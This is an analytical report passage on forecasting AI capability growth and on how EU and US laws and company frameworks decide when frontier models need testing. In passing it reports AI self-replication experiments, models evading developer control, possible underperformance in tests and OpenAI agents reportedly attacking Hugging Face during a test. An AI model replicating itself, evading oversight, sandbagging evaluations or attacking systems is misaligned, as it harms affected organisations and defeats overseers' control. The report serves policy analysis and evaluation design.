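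A task can go from never passed to always passed between successive models. Opus 4.5 never passed a RE-Bench task that involves training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 passed it every time. With the usual eight attempts per model, no successes put the true rate below about 31 percent and eight successes put it above about 69 percent, so luck is unlikely to explain the change. The pass mark may explain it, because the model's goal in RE-Bench tasks is to make something work as well as possible, and a steady improvement in the result would look like a sudden jump once it crossed the mark.

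The average success rate across many tasks of the same length rises slowly. On Opus 4.6's curve, raising it from 10 to 90 percent would take between ten and eleven doublings of the horizon. On the steeper curve from METR's recalculation, it would take about seven. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is two to three years. A regulator concerned about one particular task, such as a certain kind of attack, can't count on such a gradual warning.

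The most discussed recent jump between models is weak evidence of acceleration. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee doubts that anyone can tell whether this is a real acceleration or a statistical artefact. The existing trend, a doubling every 89 days, would have produced a 1.6-fold increase in that time, and the excess over that is small compared with the 5-to-66-hour interval around the 12-hour estimate.

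The arrival of reasoning models is better evidence of a jump. METR's estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was about 5 minutes on the newer tasks. Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, released that December. That is an eightfold rise in seven months, compared with a doubling under the older trend. Models released in between may have scored between these two figures, making the rise more gradual, but its timing matches the jump on PlanBench.

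Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but the longer-run evidence does not suggest a sudden jump. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar acceleration on three other measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. As with the replication results, this evidence does not isolate the effect of scale, because successive model releases differ in more than size.

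METR's November update included tasks whose results are hard to check. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Grading the quality of every design would show whether the models are improving before they produce a useful one.

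## How well indices and expert forecasts have tracked progress

Even if some abilities jump from one model size to the next, a regulator could still plan ahead if progress over calendar time were predictable. Time horizons track that progress on one kind of task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so that researchers can compare models that were evaluated on different tests or released so far apart that the older tests have become too easy.

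The method comes from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability (its score on the index), D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Software estimates every C, D and α together from the models' benchmark scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if the index rises in a straight line over time, that trend is not built into the method. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

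### The pace before and after 2024

On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to two Epoch AI pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. Scores change slightly as new data come in, and a later edition lists GPT-4 at 126.2. A leading model's score is uncertain by about three points either way.

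Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI also measured from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and found a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The pre-April 2024 rate is less certain because it depends partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI advises readers to treat with caution.

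A forecast based on the old trend would have been too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130 points in June 2024, and adding 8 points a year gives about 148 for September 2026, 19 points below Astra. The best models had already passed 148 by August 2025. A forecast made that August would have been much closer. The index rose at 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and extending that line gives 166 for September 2026. Starting the line at o1 gives 162, which is still fairly close. These forecasts are reconstructed from current scores, but they suggest that the index is predictable as long as developers keep training models in roughly the same way. The switch to reasoning models broke the trend, and there was no sign of it in the earlier scores.

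Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to determine how fast progress will be in a few years.

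An Effective Altruism Forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, questions whether the speed-up is real. It compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model determines the distance between scores, so equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. It adds that the index and the time horizons may share a measurement error, in which case their agreement about 2024 is weak evidence. One of Epoch AI's own results gives some support to this doubt about the speed-up. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and is unlike the tasks developers have been training for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

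### A smooth index made of abrupt tests

Suppose 40 tests each jump from 0 to 100 percent overnight, one test per month. The average rises by a steady 2.5 points a month, which gives no sign that any test jumped. The index is more sophisticated than an average, but it hides abrupt changes in the same way. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. The last row converts index points into time, assuming 14 points a year.

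| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 on the index | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |
| Time needed | 2.5 years | 11 months |

Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, then solved the last one that no AI had solved.

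The correction explains little of this rise. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the first version of FrontierMath an error rate of 43 percent. If Tier 4 had the same rate and no model could get credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score was 57 percent, so the original 5 percent would correspond to about 9 percent on a test without errors.

The index rose by about 20 points between those two dates. If a forecaster in July 2025 had known this in advance, predicting the Tier 4 score from a starting point of 5 percent would still have depended on the slope. The formula gives 20 percent with WeirdML's slope and 76 percent with ARC-AGI's. Reaching 97.6 percent takes a slope of about 0.34, steeper than either. Models had solved only two or three problems by July 2025, too few to estimate the slope, so even a perfect forecast of the index would barely have narrowed the range of plausible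 scores on this one test.

A regulator worried about one dangerous ability is in the same position, or a worse one. If every model scores zero on a test of that ability, nobody can estimate the test's difficulty or slope, and the index can stay on trend all year while scores on that test rise from zero to nearly full marks.

### One general ability or several

The index treats capability as a single quantity. That would be good enough for a regulator if all abilities rose together, and Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that they largely do. Whether a combined score like theirs measures a real ability is a question of *construct validity*, psychologists' term for whether a test measures what its designers intend.

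*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, analysed the scores of 4,395 public models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. The standard statistical method, which assumes that scores rise linearly with ability, produced one dominant factor that explained 72 percent of the variation the tasks share. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size.

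He then assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score, and added each model's size to the analysis. This produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. The first, which covers counting and simple formulas, rises in fairly small models. The second covers logical steps and a feel for meaning, such as recognising sarcasm. The third covers keeping track of changes over several steps, and mainly the largest models have it. Each successive factor rises at larger model sizes and more steeply.

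Kearns credits the improvement to separating size from ability, but a version with the S-curve and no information about size gave almost the same three factors. The split therefore seems to come mostly from the shape of the curve. This weakens his case against a general ability, but not the finding that different abilities rise at different sizes.

He also tested how well the factors predict a task the software has not seen. For each task, he fitted the prediction to the lowest 80 percent of scores and checked it against the rest. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for one based on Ruan and colleagues' approach, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predicting from several abilities was much more accurate than predicting from size alone, which had an error of 3.56. Some predictions were still badly wrong. The largest error, 5.88, was on a task about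 working out timetables, one of those that depend on the late-rising third factor.

Scores on some pairs of tasks are also much more closely correlated than on others. The most similar pair had a correlation of 0.93. For a sports task and a puzzle about who is lying, it was 0.11, so a model's score on one barely predicts its score on the other. None of the 19 tasks concerns safety, so this study can't show how closely an ability such as hacking follows the general trend. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, refits the index with four separate skills, partly because some tests that people find trivial are hard for models.

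### What forecasters expected

Forecasters can use information that a fitted line leaves out, such as what developers are working on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025. The website AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

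| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
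| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated software repair and public concern, and underestimated computer use, cybersecurity and revenue. Pimpale and colleagues' trend line for the best agents was also too high for software repair. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than the starting score of 2 percent makes it look, because the sudden part of that year's rise came from OpenAI's o3, whose result was public early enough for many forecasters to use it. Those forecasters had to predict a rise from 24 to 40 percent, which is much easier than predicting one from 2 percent.

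The largest benchmark error was on cybersecurity, which matters more to a regulator than mathematics does. Epoch AI reviewed the reasons a few dozen people gave for their forecasts. Some had judged the test hard without extrapolating from its existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings went up. If the questions were independent and those probabilities right, all three would go up about one time in eight, so the result is only weak evidence that forecasters underestimated the risks. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

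The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel that includes AI scientists, economists and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record at prediction. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

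The apparent five-year error rests on a small test. A reader pointed out below the post that it had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent. Earlier models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three, so the field as a whole had advanced less than the record score implies. The error does fit a pattern, since the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, including MMLU.

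The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent on the same test by 2030. Across all the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, so choosing the right expert would remove at most about half of that variation.

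### The cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures an 80% time horizon for hacking, on self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

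The first revision cut the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which raises the projected growth in the horizon over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. After a year, a government that had prepared its defences for the November trend would be ready for a horizon only about half as long as the February trend implied.

AISI had tested the February estimate by leaving out each model in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range shows only how well the past models agree, and the next two models fell outside the trend. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction and says it is unclear whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

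The test is now too easy to show whether progress has sped up again. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

### Models that the public has not seen

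The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily or accelerate sharply between now and 2030. A sharp acceleration could happen if AI starts to do much of AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the index to detect such an acceleration.

METR tried something similar at Anthropic, which let METR's researchers examine internal data between August and October 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

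The result depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could instead suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

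Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts the true speed-up in Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks between 1.3 and 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't judge how serious these problems are, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reason to withhold them from competitors, but not from a regulator that can receive them in confidence. A regulator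 that tracks only released models wouldn't see such an acceleration until months after it began.

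## What triggers testing under current laws and company policies

Thorough testing of a frontier model takes skilled staff, time and money, so laws and company policies need a rule for when it is required. Legislators have mostly chosen a compute threshold, because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone knows what the model can do. AI companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, which relate more directly to the danger but require tests to check. The laws use compute to determine which developers have duties, and one of those duties is usually to set capability thresholds and act on them.

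### The EU's presumption

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's online edition of *Article 51*, as the law stood on 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter this class. The model can have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The Commission can also designate a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such models.

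A company that puts a model on the EU market must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company may argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. Otherwise the company must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

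For designations, Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
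- the number of registered end users.

Only the fifth criterion in the annex involves testing what the model can do, and the annex sets no score that would trigger a designation. The Commission can change the criteria. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

The Act defines "high impact" capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model released in 2029 might be as good at hacking as the best models of 2026 but ordinary for its time. Its developer could argue that its capabilities aren't high impact, although it could do as much damage to an unprotected hospital network as the 2026 models. For some dangers, defences may have improved by then and attackers may already have other models as good, but that seems a poor assumption to build into a rule that covers all dangers.

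Article 51 also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and progress can be a reason to raise or lower it. The Commission says the purpose of any update is to keep singling out the most advanced models, which would mean raising the threshold as more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP. But as better methods achieve the same ability with less compute, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep catching that ability. Under Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks, which favours lowering the threshold.

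### Three state laws

The American laws set a higher compute threshold. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a frontier model in almost the same words, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. In all three, the total includes compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

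| Law | Compute test | Revenue test for the main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, open to rebuttal | None | In application since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

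Under the revenue test, a developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations doesn't have to publish a safety framework or any assessment of catastrophic risk if it had less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It still has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model. A well-funded company that has not yet started selling its products could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world without publishing a safety framework or risk assessment.

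Unlike the EU law, the state laws have no procedure for designating a dangerous model below the compute threshold. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 shows that legislators removed such models and a requirement for independent audits from the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The Legislature acknowledges in the law that smaller or less advanced models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require further legislation.

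New York also narrowed its law before it took effect. The original version covered models made by *distillation*, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The amended definition doesn't mention distillation. Covering distilled models was a sensible exception to a compute threshold, because they can have much of the larger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute. The amendment makes the law more dependent on compute alone.

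Congress may still set a national rule through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill originally would have barred states from adding certain duties of their own, but one of its sponsors announced in November that stricter state laws would remain in force.

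### From the law to the company's own thresholds

All three state laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. None of the laws requires a particular test or sets a level of ability at which a developer must stop. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

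These laws make a company's promises enforceable, but the company can change them. In California, it must publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. In Illinois, an auditor will check each year whether the company has met the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, but a company could pass even if its thresholds are far too high.

The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

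Self-replication could count as evading control. Acquiring resources counts only if the model steals or extorts them, so a system that earned money legitimately would fall outside the definition. The definition also leaves out almost all persuasion. A model that defrauded people of a billion dollars on its own might qualify, since the listed crimes include theft by false pretence, but one that swung an election would not. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition also excludes harm that builds up through millions of small ones, which is how persuasion is most likely to do damage.

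Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer sets tiers based on what a model can do and must include at least one tier that none of its models has reached. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it, and may have to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. But the developer decides where the tiers lie, subject to the European Commission's supervision.

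### How the companies word their thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one at "Critical" could open routes that didn't exist before. For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

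Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) sets "critical capability levels" for several dangers. The level for harmful manipulation describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The framework also sets an alert threshold below each level, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. A model that has reached a critical level needs a *safety case* before general release, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

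Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version's thresholds cover weapons, opportunities for large-scale sabotage by an AI system that people rely on, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Crossing a threshold therefore no longer guarantees a pause, though a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on.

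These thresholds are defined by real-world effects rather than benchmark scores. That is reasonable, because scores can rise when questions leak or stop being informative once models pass every task. But someone then has to judge whether test results indicate "severe harm" or a "well-defended" target. Google DeepMind's alert system also works poorly when an ability jumps suddenly. In Palisade Research's replication tests, the success rate rose from 16 to 81 percent between two releases, so an alert set at 30 percent would have gone off only when the ability was already close to full strength.

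The abilities examined in the preceding sections get very uneven treatment:

| Rule or policy | Persuasion | Replication | Resource acquisition | Long-horizon autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Yes, as part of loss of control | Only through "power-seeking" | On a list of capabilities to consider |
| State laws | Only large-scale fraud by a model acting alone | If the model evades control | Only theft and extortion | Not by itself |
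| OpenAI (April 2025) | No | Under research, without a threshold | No separate threshold | Under research; also through AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No | No separate threshold | No | Through sabotage and automated research |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Yes | No separate threshold | No | Through AI research and evading oversight |

OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it removed the category and said it would handle the risk through other means, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Its framework now focuses on dangers that are severe, measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Research on persuasion partly supports this decision, because persuasiveness has risen gradually with scale and most of the effect of one conversation fades. But persuasion is among the easiest of these abilities to measure, and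 models have since become more persuasive than professional canvassers. OpenAI still has to assess manipulation for the European market because it signed the EU Code, but no US state law requires it to.

All three companies have also stopped treating replication as a threshold. Their first policies, published in 2023 and 2024, all did so. Google DeepMind's described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, which covers two columns of the table. By the spring of 2025, the companies had replaced these thresholds, mostly with ones about automating AI research. In the year that followed, models completed Palisade's full replication chain much more often. The companies can fairly say that a model able to automate their research would be the more urgent danger, but their policies no longer set a level at which the ability to replicate, by itself,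 requires a response.

### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as having reached the High capability threshold for cybersecurity. The model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) describes this as a precaution. OpenAI had no proof that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

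On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

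OpenAI deserves credit for acting on uncertainty. A company that waited for proof of danger would have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards and would have benefited from weak tests. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, weak tests make the company treat more models as dangerous, so it has a reason to improve the tests. One drawback of the rule is that outsiders could learn little about Astra's capabilities from the August announcement, which could have meant that Astra had passed hard tests or that OpenAI's tests had become too easy.

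High and Critical also came only 208 days apart, less than the year California allows between companies' reviews of their frameworks. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the time horizon for hacking would have grown less than threefold between the two dates. The newest models beat that trend, but even steady growth can carry a model through two levels in quick succession if the levels are close together, and the names "High" and "Critical" don't indicate how far apart they are.

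OpenAI released Astra even though the model had reached Critical, because the policy allows a release if the safeguards are good enough. The decision therefore depended on how well OpenAI could stop customers from using an ability the model has, and OpenAI made that judgement itself. Axios reported in August that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, so the definitions may soon change.

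### Gains that training compute does not count

A compute threshold assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute this as a basis for regulation. They divide the improvements that come from outside the base model into three kinds:

- *Inference gain* comes from spending more computing power when the model is answering, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts.
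- *Systems gain* comes from tools, scaffolds, teams of cooperating agents, or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.
- *Asset gain* comes from things that the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data on software flaws, or specialised laboratory equipment.

Using more computation at inference can make up for some missing training. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own draft answers, which let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini on some tasks. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally better Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Making many attempts also helps when success is easy to recognise, as it is for someone breaking into a computer.

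Scaffolds, the software and tools built around a model, have already improved what models can do in hacking. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown flaw in real software. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign. Building a scaffold is cheap compared with training a model, and anyone can copy the design once it is public.

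The effect of restricted assets is the hardest to measure, because the people who hold them rarely publish results. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as training with a thousand times more compute would have. On such a task, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would do as well as one trained with 10^26, the threshold in the state laws. A gain that large can't be typical, but a company's safety testers would need the data to find it.

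The laws cover few of these gains. None counts the compute a model uses after training. The European Commission says a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. A scaffold needs no training, so adding one doesn't meet this threshold. The state laws require a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of its model, but the developer decides what that means. The rule also doesn't apply when a customer builds a better scaffold.

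Small models fall below the thresholds even without such help. A common rule of thumb, which is accurate for GPT-3, estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token. In Palisade's experiment, the Qwen model that spread across three prepared machines had 27 billion parameters. By this rule, its developer would have had to train it on about 62 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times as many as GPT-3, to reach the EU threshold, and on ten times that number to reach the state threshold.

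### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter. This benchmark puts a model into game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

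Astra's training compute was the same in both tests, so a compute threshold would treat them the same. If a law instead required action at a score of 80 percent, Astra would be below the threshold with one harness and far above it with the other. The foundation rightly treats 62.7 percent as the fair figure for comparing models, but 99.9 percent is the better guide for a safety decision, because a customer with access to the same features can get that performance.

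The main objection to Goemans and colleagues' argument is that the base model still sets the limit on what scaffolds and extra inference can achieve, and the same benchmark also supports this objection. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent. New models raised the best score on the standard harness by about 62 points in six months, while the change of harness added 37. Part of the 62-point rise probably came from better training on similar tasks, but none of it came from the harness, which stayed the same. The two scores for Astra also don't show how OpenAI's features would affect a weaker model's score.

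Goemans and colleagues accept that most impressive scaffolds have used models at or near the frontier. They reply that improvements outside the model still increase the number of people who can do something dangerous, even if the most capable system is always built on the newest model. This seems right, and it makes their claim more modest than it first appears. They want regulators to keep the rules for models and add others, such as duties for companies that build unusually capable systems on other people's models. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would share its regulatory burden with others under such a scheme, but that is no reason to reject the argument.

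They add that progress in models and progress in scaffolds may multiply each other. Better models need simple tools less, but they may benefit more from complicated scaffolds with many agents. If so, a scaffold that does nothing for this year's model could make a large difference to next year's, and tests of the scaffold with this year's model would understate the gain.

### Compute as a first filter

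There is still a good case for keeping compute thresholds, as long as nobody treats them as a measure of danger. A developer has to plan its training compute to buy or rent the processors, so it can notify a regulator before the model exists, which is earlier than any capability test could be run. The calculation takes very little work, and the result doesn't depend on how hard testers tried or whether the model performed below its ability in a test.

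Compute also remains a fair guide to which models are likely to show a new ability first. Within a model family, general ability rises steadily with compute, so it makes sense to start with the models trained with the most compute. A high threshold spares most companies any paperwork, which was one of the California Legislature's stated aims.

If the first filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to run some tests or argue for an exemption, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody is obliged to examine that model. The second mistake is much worse, so the threshold should be fairly low, with an easy exemption for developers whose models turn out to be weak. The EU's rule is closer to this than the state laws are, because its compute threshold is a tenth of theirs, the company can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

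The tenfold difference between 10^25 and 10^26 matters more for some abilities than for others. For persuasion, it matters less than one new round of post-training did for GPT-4o. For an ability that appears abruptly with scale, it could be the difference between a model always failing and usually succeeding.

Any fixed compute threshold will also become less useful as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would drop below the state threshold within eight months. By then somebody should have tested the larger models that first had the ability, so regulators would know what to look for in smaller ones. California, New York and Illinois would still need a legal way to act on that knowledge.

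## How a government could build tests that give warning

A government can use a compute threshold to identify the models that need testing, but any warning has to come from the tests. A useful test measures something that changes before a model has the full dangerous ability. If a government records only complete successes, it won't detect the ability until a model has it.

Suppose a government fears that criminals will use an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and hold its patient records to ransom. The design below uses this example throughout.

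### From a threat to a set of tasks

The design starts with a *threat model*, which describes who might cause the harm, what resources they have and which steps they would have to complete. In the hospital case, the attackers might be a group with modest technical skill, $20,000 and a month. Their agent would have to find a way into the network, gain administrator access, reach the records and the backups, and lock them before anyone stops it. These details determine how well defended the test network should be and how much computing power the testers should give the agent.

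The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among AI companies, describes three kinds of assessment that can follow from a threat model:

- A *relative* assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe.
- A *bottleneck* assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think attackers lack.
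- A *threat simulation* runs a large part of the scenario from start to finish, for instance by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't.

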